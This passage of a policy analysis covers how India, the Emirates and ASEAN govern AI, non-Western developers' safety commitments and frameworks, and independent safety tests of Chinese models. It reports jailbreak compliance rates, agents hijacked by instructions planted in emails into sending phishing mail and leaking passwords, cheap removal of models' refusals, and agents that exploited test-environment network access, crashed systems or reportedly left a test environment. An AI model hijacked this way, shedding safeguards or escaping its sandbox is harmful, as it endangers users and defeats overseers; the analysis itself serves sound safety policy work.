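India's AI guidelines, published in November 2025, recommend relying mainly on existing laws, such as those on data protection and consumer rights, instead of passing a general AI law. One of their seven principles is "innovation over restraint". This is closer to the US approach than to the EU's, but India has still regulated particular problems, as in February 2026, when it required labels on realistic AI-generated images, audio and video. The guidelines also call for databases of AI incidents in India and for tests suited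 to its languages and social divisions, which foreign rules would be unlikely to cover well.

The United Arab Emirates has relied on general principles and business agreements more than on a comprehensive AI law. Its government published a twelve-point AI charter in 2024. That year Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati company G42, which had been cutting its ties with Chinese suppliers under American pressure. The deal came with binding assurances to the American and Emirati governments on security and responsible use of AI. The Emirates accepted conditions from the United States, whose chips and investment it wanted, but it also continued to use Chinese technology. In September 2025 G42 and a university in Abu Dhabi released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on the free weights of Qwen, a Chinese model.

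Rules did follow technology to Abu Dhabi, but the technology was American and the supplier could withhold it. Zhang's mechanism seems to work better for chips, cloud services and finance than for published weights. It gives Washington more influence than Beijing as long as the best chips are American, although buyers may resent the conditions and look for substitutes. Capelouto reports that the American government's decision to cut off foreigners' access to Fable in June 2026 increased other countries' interest in technology that didn't depend on the United States.

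### ASEAN's guides and its members' laws

ASEAN published a guide to AI ethics and governance in February 2024 and a supplement on generative AI a year later, according to *What is Shaping Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Policies in Southeast Asia?* (Fong, 2026). Both are voluntary. The guide draws heavily on an earlier framework from Singapore, a small country without a frontier laboratory. Singapore therefore influenced its neighbours by having a usable text ready, without giving anyone an AI model.

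ASEAN members remain free to set their own rules. Vietnam has a binding law, Singapore has its testing toolkit and Malaysia has set up a national AI office. The Lowy Institute attributes this flexible approach to how little the members have in common politically or economically, and notes that it has drawbacks. A company selling a medical chatbot in every member state may still have to satisfy several sets of rules. Turobov (2025), in *ASEAN's AI 'Third Way' is a masterclass in geopolitical strategy*, argues that the region has turned policymaking into a source of power without having a global AI champion. Another Lowy article, *The quiet regionalisation of AI governance*, claims that blocs like ASEAN move fast enough "to make rules stick". The dates of the guides support the claim about speed, but it is harder to believe that the rules will stick when ASEAN can't punish anyone for ignoring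 them.

Chinese commentators have noticed the region's independence. In Global Times, a researcher at a Chinese government think tank welcomes regional rule-making but warns that "excessively stringent" rules could become trade barriers. He also wants regions to stay open to foreign companies that comply with their rules. An American technology company might make similar arguments. China's exporters would benefit from open markets and light regulation in Southeast Asia, whether or not the region copies Chinese law.

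None of these governments consistently follows one foreign government's approach. Korea combines European categories with an American threshold, India prefers existing laws, the Emirates accept American conditions in return for chips, and ASEAN lets its members differ. They can choose among approaches partly because open weights are available without conditions. A government that gets a strong model for free has one less reason to accept another country's rules, including those of the country where the model was developed.

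## What non-Western developers have promised and published

An AI company can adopt a foreign safety practice without waiting for its government. Seven non-Western developers have signed the same voluntary promises as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including a promise to publish a safety framework. Two of the seven, Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates, have clearly published one. The three Chinese signatories apparently have not.

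### From a threshold to a decision not to release

The promises cover five practices, which American and British laboratories developed mostly in 2023 and 2024. To see how they fit together, suppose a company worries that its next model could help someone make a dangerous virus.

The company starts by setting a severe-risk threshold, which the model crosses if biology graduates plan the work much better with the model's help than with a search engine. The company then tests the model before release, including a version not trained to refuse, since refusals could hide what the model can do. It also gives outside evaluators access so that they can look for problems its own staff missed, and it publishes the results in a system card. If the model has crossed the threshold, the company adds safeguards, and if these can't reduce the risk enough, it stops developing the model or doesn't release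 it.

The company writes all this down in its safety framework in advance, because if it chose a threshold after seeing the results, it could easily adjust it until the model passed. The commitment to stop is the hardest of the five to keep, because the company may have to give up a product that its competitors will sell anyway.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first well-known safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised to pause training if its models' abilities exceeded what its safety measures could handle, whatever its competitors were doing. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, reports in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) that Anthropic now says only that it would consider a pause, depending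 partly on what its competitors are doing.

Other leading companies have made similar changes. OpenAI can now adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour, Google DeepMind has effectively cancelled the pause commitments in its earlier frameworks, and Meta has weakened its own. One of the institute's reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic still got the best grade of the nine companies for its framework, because of its definitions, risk tiers and provision for outside review.

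The fifth premise of the argument about open models was that non-Western suppliers may not follow Western laboratories' safety practices. Those practices had become less strict by 2026. A developer in Hangzhou or Seoul that copied Anthropic's policy in 2024 would have promised more than a developer that copied it in late 2026.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

The practices became a set of joint promises at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK government, which hosted the summit with South Korea, emphasised that companies from China and the Emirates had agreed not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered commitments. Signatories undertook to:

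- assess risks before deploying a model and, as appropriate, before and during training;
- set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, explain how they chose them and give specific examples;
- say in advance what they would do if a model reached a threshold and, "in the extreme", not develop or deploy it at all;
- assign staff and resources to the work;
- tell the public how they were carrying out these promises, and explain how outsiders were involved.

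They also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

The text gives companies considerable discretion. They choose their own thresholds, and they may withhold commercially sensitive details if publishing them would do the company disproportionate harm. They can also change their approach if they publicly explain why. That clause allows many changes, but a framework under which a company might exceed its thresholds because its competitors had is hard to reconcile with the promise not to develop or deploy a model above them, which has no exception for competition.

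The commitments apply only to frontier AI, which they define as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", not as models above a fixed level of capability. A company six months behind the leaders could therefore argue that its models are not covered, even if they can do things that were considered dangerous when the leaders' models reached the same level.

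They also did not agree on a separate rule for publishing weights, though they promised to protect unreleased weights from theft. Publishing weights presumably counts as deployment, so the thresholds should apply. But since users can train away a published model's refusals, the developer has to judge the model as if it had none. OpenAI did something like this before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025, when it trained the larger one to be better at biology and hacking to see how capable an attacker could make it.

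Five of the sixteen companies that signed in Seoul were non-Western: Zhipu (now called Z.ai), Naver, Samsung Electronics, G42 and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. MLex (2025) reported that the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025, along with the American companies Nvidia and Magic. This was three days before the summit set as the deadline for publishing a framework.

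### The Chinese version

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a domestic set of AI Safety Commitments. Only one of them had signed in Seoul, although the organisers there had approached Chinese companies. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found some wording identical to the Seoul text and concluded that it had probably directly inspired the Chinese commitments.

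| | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16, later 20 | 17 |
| Testing by people who try to make the model misbehave | Yes | Yes |
| Openness about abilities and limits | Yes | Yes |
| Thresholds for intolerable risk, with steps to take if a model crosses them | Yes | No |
| Specific promise on open-source projects | No | Yes, to take appropriate safety measures |
| Security of data and infrastructure | Briefer | More detailed |
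| Who organised it | The British and South Korean governments | An industry alliance guided by China's industry ministry |

The biggest difference is that the Chinese commitments set no thresholds, so a company can test a model thoroughly, describe its dangers accurately and still release it without breaking them. Singer suggests that Beijing may have considered red lines too restrictive when it wanted to show businesses that it welcomed AI. The open-source promise is relevant to companies like DeepSeek that publish their weights, but "appropriate" measures could mean almost anything.

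One possible advantage of the Chinese commitments is that they could lead to a law. The industry alliance behind them had also worked on recommendations and a joint pledge in 2019 and 2020, which Singer says laid the groundwork for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. By the autumn of 2026, the commitments had not led to a law on dangerous capabilities. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that China's latest AI Safety Governance Framework listed risks such as models deceiving their evaluators, but imposed no mandatory duties based on what a model could do.

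Chinese organisations issued a second version of the December 2024 commitments at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, under the China AI Safety and Development Association. It put slightly more emphasis on international cooperation and on preventing frontier risks, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. DeepSeek, China's best-known model developer, did not sign the new version, though that doesn't mean it had withdrawn its earlier promises. In its founding document, the association went further than the companies did, calling for early-warning thresholds for AI that might pose catastrophic risks.

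### Who has published a framework

In October 2025, AI Frontiers reported that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and that compliance among other signatories was patchy. METR, an American research organisation that evaluates AI models, listed twelve companies with published frontier safety policies in 2025, all of them Seoul signatories. The table combines these findings with the Future of Life Institute's evidence, which runs to 3 June 2026.

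| Signatory | Published framework | Thresholds and power to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | None by June 2026 | None published |
| MiniMax | None by October 2025 | None published |
| 01.AI | None by October 2025 | None published |
| Naver | Yes, June 2024 | Some; may withhold a risky system until safer |
| G42 | Yes, February 2025 | Yes, for biological and cyber threats |
| Samsung Electronics | Not on METR's list | None found |
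| Technology Innovation Institute | Not on METR's list | None found |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes, mostly not numerical; pause now conditional |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes; leadership can overrule its safety advisers |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes; unclear who can halt a release |
| Meta | Yes | Yes, but not disclosed; no board power over deployment |
| xAI | Yes | Yes, but nobody has defined authority to enforce them |
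| Amazon, Cohere, Magic, Microsoft, Nvidia | Yes | Varies |
| Mistral | None by June 2026 | None published |
| IBM, Inflection | Not on METR's list | None found |

The 2025 finding still held for Z.ai in June 2026. The evidence on MiniMax and 01.AI is older. SemiAnalysis's review, which covered MiniMax's releases up to 15 September 2026, gives no sign that the company had changed course. No major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control dangers, tests a framework would normally require. 01.AI matters less because it stopped training the largest models around the time it signed and may have no frontier model for a framework to cover.

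Two of the seven non-Western signatories and ten of the thirteen Western ones were on METR's list. These are small numbers, and a company missing from the list could have published something relevant under another title. The non-Western results also differ by country. None of China's three signatories was on the list, while one of South Korea's two and one of the Emirates' two were. Being based outside North America and Europe evidently doesn't prevent a company from publishing a framework, and Mistral, which is based in Paris, was not on the list.

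Naver's framework treats loss of control and misuse separately. For loss of control, it calls for checks on the company's most capable models every three months, or sooner if performance rises sixfold. That rise triggers testing but does not itself define an intolerable risk. For misuse, Naver considers what a system is for and how much protection it needs, and can hold back a risky system until it has added safeguards. G42's framework is closer to the American ones. It sets a level of protection for each level of ability in biology and hacking, and commits the company to restrict deployment or pause development if it can't provide that protection.

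The practice is also less voluntary than the Western figure suggests. California's SB 53 has required the largest frontier developers to publish frameworks since January 2026, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to write them. The Future of Life Institute notes that American companies published fuller versions as legal deadlines approached. Mistral signed the European code, so it may have given regulators a framework without publishing it.

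For open-weight models, the gap is wider than the table shows. Meta wrote its first framework in February 2025 with open release in mind, and said it would keep a high-risk model inside the company and stop developing one with critical risks it could not reduce. The leading Chinese suppliers of open weights have no comparable public rule. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot did not sign the Seoul commitments, so they have broken no promise made there, but outsiders cannot tell what capability, if any, would stop them from publishing a model.

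### Thirty-one results from 857 releases

SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released by nine Chinese companies between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies were Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Tencent and Z.ai. SemiAnalysis could match published safety results to a particular model for 31 releases, or 3.6%, and only nine of those had results by launch day. It found no safety disclosure for 813 releases.

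The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* explains that a disclosure had to give specific results for a named model. Tests of toxicity, privacy, refusals, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards) or dangerous capabilities qualified, but a general statement that the company had tested the model did not. The 31 releases therefore include some with results on offensive language and nothing on weapons, so fewer than 31 probably had system cards in the stricter sense.

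The 3.6% figure counts a small model that runs on a phone the same as a flagship, and it includes releases from 2021, before system cards were common anywhere. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies, which also release many minor models without much documentation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports or system cards for some of their major launches. A fairer comparison would include only each company's most capable model each year. The finding that no major Chinese developer had published dangerous-capability tests across all three fields is better evidence than the 3.6%, because it concerns frontier models.

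Twenty-two of the 31 disclosures came after launch. DeepSeek, for example, released R1's weights in January 2025 and published a substantial safety evaluation that September, with a peer-reviewed paper in *Nature*. The evaluation was useful to researchers, but it came too late for anyone to use it to argue for delaying the release.

Chinese developers describe their safety work in general terms. DeepSeek says it carries out assessments and adversarial testing throughout development, according to Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks*. It advises people who use its models as agents to limit the agents' permissions and require human approval for significant actions. Alibaba lists principles such as reliability and human oversight, and Tencent has what it calls an AI safety framework, covering data, algorithms and operations. Developers that promised frameworks in Seoul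 have to specify in them which risks are intolerable, so Tencent's document is not equivalent to those frameworks merely because of its name.

Some practices changed during 2026. Concordia AI, a safety research organisation based in Beijing and Singapore, published its yearly report *State of AI Safety in China* on 14 July. In the following months, its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, covered a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance and limits on offensive cyber work by Moonshot's Kimi. In a staged release, a developer gives some users access before others, which leaves time to find problems while it can still fix them. A survey of policies could miss these changes because none required a published framework. The companies could also reverse them without breaking any public commitment.

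### Red lines and yellow lines in Shanghai

The most detailed Chinese equivalent of a Western safety framework is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published with Concordia AI in July 2025. It covers the whole process, from identifying risks and setting thresholds to testing, mitigation and deciding who is responsible.

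It uses two kinds of threshold. A red line marks a risk that would be intolerable, and a yellow line is an early warning that a model is getting close. Together they define three zones:

| Zone | Position | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below the yellow line | Release normally and keep monitoring |
| Yellow | Between the lines | Strengthen safeguards and control who gets access |
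| Red | Beyond the red line | Suspend deployment, development or both |

To decide which zone a model belongs in, evaluators consider its abilities, the setting in which people will use it, and who or what might cause the harm. For example, a hypothetical model that can write working attacks on the software that controls power stations might stay in the yellow zone if only twenty of the operator's engineers used it, on a closed system. The same model might move into the red zone if its developer published the weights, because anyone, including attackers, could then use it without being monitored.

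A yellow line is useful because tests are imprecise and models improve in jumps. A developer with only a red line might find one model safely below it and the next well past it. But a yellow line helps only if the developer tests often enough to notice when a model crosses it, and can still control access to the model. Once the weights are public, most of the measures recommended for the yellow zone are unavailable.

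The laboratory and Concordia also tested Chinese and foreign models against the framework, partly with software from Britain's AISI, which is some evidence that testing methods spread between countries. AI Frontiers calls this a significant step in a field that was still far less mature than its American and British counterparts. The framework resembles what the Seoul signatories promised, though the laboratory was not one of them. The laboratory trains its own models but has no authority over DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot, so those companies don't have to suspend a release if the laboratory's tests put it in the red zone.

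China is developing other kinds of outside evaluation. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, invites companies to register for safety assessments. A state-backed testing body expanded its benchmark in 2026 to include frontier risks, according to AI Safety in China. These programmes might eventually give companies a reason to adopt thresholds, but for now a company can take part without saying what result would stop a release.

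### How the Future of Life Institute grades companies

The Future of Life Institute's index compares companies on more than their frameworks. The Summer 2026 edition, published in July and still the latest listed on the institute's website in early December, uses 37 indicators in six areas. Staff collected public documents, benchmark results and news reports, and sent each company 35 questions. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, judging for themselves which indicators mattered most. The institute averaged their grades in each area, then averaged the six results to get an overall score on the American scale, where an A is 4.0 and anything below 0.7 is a fail.

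| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D- |
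| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | D- |

The three Chinese companies scored well below the three leaders, but two of them scored higher than an American company and all three scored higher than a French one. The institute concludes that inadequate safety is a global problem. Z.ai and DeepSeek both scored lower than in the previous edition. No company got above a D+ for its plans to prevent an existential disaster, and six, including Meta, failed.

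Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer the questions, and the institute calls it more transparent than its Chinese peers. Reviewers credited it with some useful arrangements for responding to incidents and managing risks from models used inside the company. Alibaba earned credit for disclosing its models' tendency to misbehave. The report attributes both companies' ratings largely to Chinese regulation rather than their own safety leadership. It calls leaving the most serious risks entirely to the government "complete passivity".

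The index is an imperfect measure of practice. Several of its information-sharing indicators reward participation in Western-led schemes, such as the G7's reporting process, the European code and the Seoul commitments, and another rewards answering the institute's own questions. A Chinese company that did the same work for a Chinese regulator would get less credit, although the institute tried to reduce this bias by giving reviewers a summary of Chinese law. Mistral told AFP that the method did not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral publishes open models, which might excuse it from some measures that only a closed service can apply, but not from testing a model before release.

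The grades also cover only three non-Western developers, all Chinese, so they cannot support a claim about non-Western developers in general. Moonshot, MiniMax and ByteDance are absent, as are Naver, Samsung, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute.

### Tests that nobody publishes

A Chinese company that publishes no system card may well have extensive test results. Chinese rules require companies to assess many public chatbots before launch and register them with the authorities. A national standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. Most of these risks concern what the model says, such as subversive, discriminatory or illegal content. The regulator sees the results, but companies do not have to publish them. The results would show that a company tests before release, but probably not whether those tests cover help with biological weapons.

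Publication can also make a company look more careful than it is. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders finished some of their testing only after its own staff had been using the model widely. An accurate system card published on launch day would still leave that earlier period unexamined. The institute had to assume that companies' official reports were truthful, and it found almost no genuinely independent reviews of companies' safety tests. xAI has written thresholds but no procedure linking them to its release decisions.

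A government can limit what a willing company discloses. Colville reports in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that Z.ai set up a public list of software vulnerabilities found by GLM-5.3, then removed it and said that future findings would appear in state databases. China has rules on how companies may report such flaws. Caution is sensible because attackers can use a list of unrepaired flaws, though Z.ai said its list contained only flaws that were already public. A researcher who measured Z.ai's transparency by counting web pages would have recorded a decline, even if the company was testing as much as before.

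Missing documents matter less for questions that outsiders can answer by testing published weights, such as whether a model refuses to help with an attack. But outsiders cannot learn from the weights whether the company set a threshold or held back an earlier version before publication, or whether an agent attacked another company's computers during training. For those questions, disclosure is almost the only evidence they have.

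OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed such incidents in 2026, although no comprehensive federal law required them to. Chinese companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but they have no general duty to tell the public. Colville examined Chinese laboratories' technical papers and found accounts of agents that had exploited network access their test environments allowed, and of some that had crashed internal systems. None of the papers described an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment or causing an incident on another organisation's computers. This kind of incident may never have happened at a Chinese laboratory, or it may be known only to the laboratory and its regulator.

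## How non-Western models perform in safety tests

In independent tests, the leading Chinese models have been less capable than the best American ones at serious hacking and, in most comparisons, easier to persuade to help with something harmful. The hacking results are recent and fairly detailed, but most of the results on harmful requests are older. Hardly any tests of either kind cover models from South Korea, India or the United Arab Emirates.

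A capability test measures whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a network. A safeguard test measures whether it will comply with a dangerous request, made either directly or with a jailbreak. A model that agrees to every request but can't write a working attack would fail the safeguard test but be little help to a hacker. Tests for loss of control check for behaviour nobody asked for, such as a model lying about the work it has done or copying itself onto another computer.

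### Kimi K3 as a hacker

The detailed figures on K3 come from the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, K3 had to turn each of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, into a working attack. The test gives credit for stages along the way, such as crashing the program, and the last stage is being able to run any code on the target. In the other test, K3 attacked the simulated company network that AISI had used for GLM-5.2.

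| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for developing attacks | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws that gave full control, out of 41 | 0 | Not stated | 20 on average |
| Steps completed on the network, out of 32 | 17 on average | 11 on average | 28.5 on average |
| Complete network attacks, out of 10 | 1 | Not stated | 6 and 7 |

K3's one complete attack means it can sometimes take over a small, badly defended network without human help, once someone has got it inside. The simulated network is easier than a real one because it has no defenders, nothing happens when the attacker sets off an alarm, and its designers built in a way through. K3 made only ten attempts, so its one success is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

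K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The American models would normally have refused more often, but the testers had switched off their safeguards to see how capable they were, so the comparison doesn't measure how much better those safeguards would have done. Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards only a month earlier.

Moonshot has since limited Kimi's offensive cyber work, so the results may no longer apply to the company's own service, but they still apply to the weights it published in July. K3 reportedly left a test environment in August 2026. American models had comparable incidents that summer, and the Future of Life Institute's *The most urgent warning shot yet* (2026) is about one of them.

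### CAISI's other tests

In the largest American comparison of safeguards, from September 2025, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

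CAISI also tested whether attackers could hijack agents by planting instructions in what they read, such as a user's email. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average twelve times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on leading American models. In the simulation, some hijacked agents sent phishing emails or gave away passwords.

These results are out of date because DeepSeek has replaced all three models. The jailbreak was also well known, and a developer can train a model to resist a well-known technique while leaving it vulnerable to others. Open weights may not explain the difference between the two countries' models, since gpt-oss is also open-weight.

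CAISI's next two evaluations did not measure how often a model refuses harmful requests. In November 2025 CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which has also since been superseded, on hacking, programming, science, mathematics and political censorship. K2 Thinking solved 40% of one set of hacking tasks, while GPT-5 solved 73.5%. In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro's abilities and cost, and put it about eight months behind the frontier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, the gap had looked more like two months.

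To compare models across many benchmarks, CAISI used a method that examiners developed for comparing students. Each model $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$, each task $j$ has a difficulty $\delta_j$, and the model solves the task with probability

$$p_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}$$

On the scale CAISI uses to report ability, an extra 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

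The overall score gives equal weight to five subjects, only one of which is hacking. V4 Pro came within a few points of GPT-5.5 in mathematics, but it solved an estimated 32% of a set of difficult hacking puzzles, while GPT-5.5 solved 71%. The overall lag of eight months therefore understates how far V4 Pro trailed in hacking, the subject where its abilities could do the most harm.

CAISI has evaluated Chinese models four times, but its most recent comparative figures on jailbreaks are for R1-0528, which DeepSeek released in May 2025. The K3 assessment reports that the safeguards failed but gives no rate. Americans who say that current Chinese models are many times easier to misuse are often relying on a test of models that are more than a year old.

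### Weapons and terrorism

*An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* (2026) has newer evidence on refusals. The researchers tested K2.5, which Moonshot released in January, on knowledge useful for both legitimate science and weapons. It did about as well as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, but refused far fewer requests related to chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons. The researchers call their evaluation preliminary, and such tests can't show whether a beginner with the model's help could make a weapon in a real laboratory. Moonshot has since released several stronger models.

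The only third-country developer with a notable result is the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. In a pilot published in 2026, the organisation Tech Against Terrorism graded nearly 2,500 answers that 27 models gave to requests for help with terrorism. Claude and the institute's Falcon3 were rated the safest, with China's MiniMax close behind. Four of the models were closed and 23 were open-weight, and openness did not determine how well a model did.

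The testers used no jailbreaks and asked each question only once. The models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of answers, they warned that the request was dangerous and then supplied the content, so counting warnings as refusals would overstate the models' safety. Models complied with 17% of requests that stated a harmful aim and with 42% of the same requests when the person claimed to be doing research.

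The pilot had only about 90 answers for each of its 27 models. With so few answers, a refusal rate of 57% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so chance could easily have decided the order of the top three. Falcon3 is a small model from December 2024, and a small model may give less dangerous answers partly because it knows less. Falcon3's result is evidence that an Emirati developer can train a model to refuse, but not that the same safeguards would hold in a model as capable as K3.

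No comparable independent test of a current South Korean or Indian model appears to have been published by early December 2026. Naver has a safety framework but no outside test results. Outside groups have tested K3, which has no safety framework.

### Results from Beijing and Shanghai

Chinese organisations have also tested Chinese models, and some of their findings are unflattering. In 2025, Concordia AI began regularly monitoring models from 15 leading developers in several countries. According to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, only 40% of models scored above 80 out of 100 on one test of safeguards, and 20% scored below 60. Only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80 on all the safeguard tests.

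That first report also measured honesty, with a benchmark called MASK. Testers ask the model a neutral question to establish what it treats as true. They then pressure it to say otherwise, for example by telling it to play the spokesman of a company with something to hide, and check whether it contradicts its earlier answer. This separates lying from being wrong. Only four models scored above 80, and 30% scored below 50. Concordia treats dishonesty as an early warning of loss of control, because people supervising a dishonest model can't rely on what it tells them about its abilities or actions. The warning is indirect, since a model that lies in a role-play won't necessarily deceive its operators when it runs their computers.

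In its report for the first quarter of 2026, published on 29 May, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, a few weeks after launching a new version of its monitoring platform, it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

The May and August findings can both be true even though they seem to conflict, because Concordia's risk index combines what a model can do with how well its safeguards work. A new model's index can rise if the model refuses slightly more often but is much better at hacking. The change of platform might also account for some of the increase. The programme includes American developers, so neither finding is specifically about Chinese models.

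The Shanghai AI Laboratory has published two risk reports using the red and yellow lines from its framework. The first, in July 2025, tested Chinese and foreign models in seven areas. No model crossed a red line. None reached the yellow line in hacking or uncontrolled AI research, but most reached it in persuasion. The laboratory could not rule out that most had also passed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. These models are now old, and such findings date quickly. A year later, an open-weight Chinese model could complete a simulated attack on a company network.

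The second report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), appeared in February. It measures the risks of hacking, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication, and tests ways of reducing them. It no longer covers biological and chemical weapons, so it didn't resolve the most worrying uncertainty in the first report. A weakness of both reports is that the laboratory chose the thresholds as well as the tests. A model in the yellow zone has passed a point that one institute considers worrying, but another institute could reasonably have set the threshold elsewhere.

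In July 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) assessed the safety and security of 15 code-writing models, the most purely Chinese group tested. ChinAI reports the results by risk level.

| CAICT's rating | Models |
|---|---|
| Controllable risk | 1 |
| Low risk | 3 |
| Medium risk | 9 |
| High risk | 2 |

Nine of the models came from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. The test included no foreign models for comparison. In another test, CAICT found that a Chinese reasoning model gave harmful answers three times as often when testers tried to trick it. CAICT did not name the model, so customers can't avoid it, and outsiders can't repeat the test or check whether the next version is better.

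CAICT also examined R1 with the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group. They found sensitive material in 6% of the reasoning R1 wrote before its answers. Testers who grade only final answers might miss this material, though users can often read it. CAICT's categories also reflect Chinese content rules, so the 6% can't be read as a rate of dangerous advice.

In February 2026 CAICT added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its benchmark. The first results that year covered only AI agents that run on phones and similar devices. According to AI Safety in China, these agents rarely produced harmful text, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year left out much of the new benchmark, and CAICT had not said when it would run the rest.

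### Safeguards that users can remove

Anyone with an open-weight model can train away most of its refusals. In one case, researchers cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter model to roughly 1% for less than $200. Others have removed safeguards from a version of Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. Tech Against Terrorism included two such altered models in its pilot, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Removing refusals can damage a model's other abilities, especially if the model is very large.

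An example with invented numbers shows what this does to a refusal rate. Suppose that a share $m$ of the people who want to cause harm use an altered copy that never refuses. The rest use the original, which refuses a share $r$ of their requests. The share of harmful requests that get an answer is

$$m+(1-m)(1-r)$$

| Who uses the altered copy | Original refuses 50% | Original refuses 90% | Original refuses 99% |
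|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, as with a closed model | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 30% of them | 65% | 37% | 31% |
| 80% of them | 90% | 82% | 80% |

Raising the refusal rate from 90% to 99% removes nine-tenths of the harmful answers from a closed model. If 30% of would-be attackers use a copy of an open model altered so that it never refuses, the same improvement removes only about a sixth. Refusals still prevent some harm, because many people will use whichever app is already on their phone. Nobody knows what share of attackers would use an altered copy, but it is presumably much larger for criminal gangs than for angry teenagers.

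K3's size doesn't fully solve the problem, because a company with a data centre in a permissive country could run an altered copy and sell access to anybody.

Closed models can also lose their safeguards. Researchers removed them from a commercial model available only through its developer by retraining it on ten examples through the developer's paid service, for a few dollars. The developer could still withdraw that service afterwards.

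A tester therefore learns more about an open-weight model by first removing its refusals and then measuring what it can do, as OpenAI did before it released gpt-oss. It would also help to know how long the removal took, what it cost and how much ability the model lost. CAISI's 94% figure indicates how DeepSeek's model would behave if a company installed it unchanged. But a determined attacker with the weights might get nearly as much help from an otherwise identical model that complied with only 8% of requests, after spending a day removing its refusals.

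Even when the weights are unchanged, testers can get different results depending on who runs the model. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) compared Moonshot's own service with the published weights running on another company's computers. Moonshot's version had a filter and reasoned before answering, while the other did neither. The comparison is useful because people can use both versions, but it can't show whether the filter or the reasoning caused a difference, since both changed at once. The audit is also one person's self-published work.

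### What the testers stand to gain

CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls on China. It assesses the abilities of "adversary AI systems" under instructions in President Trump's AI Action Plan. When it published the DeepSeek results in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". A tester with those instructions may look harder for faults in Chinese models than in American ones.

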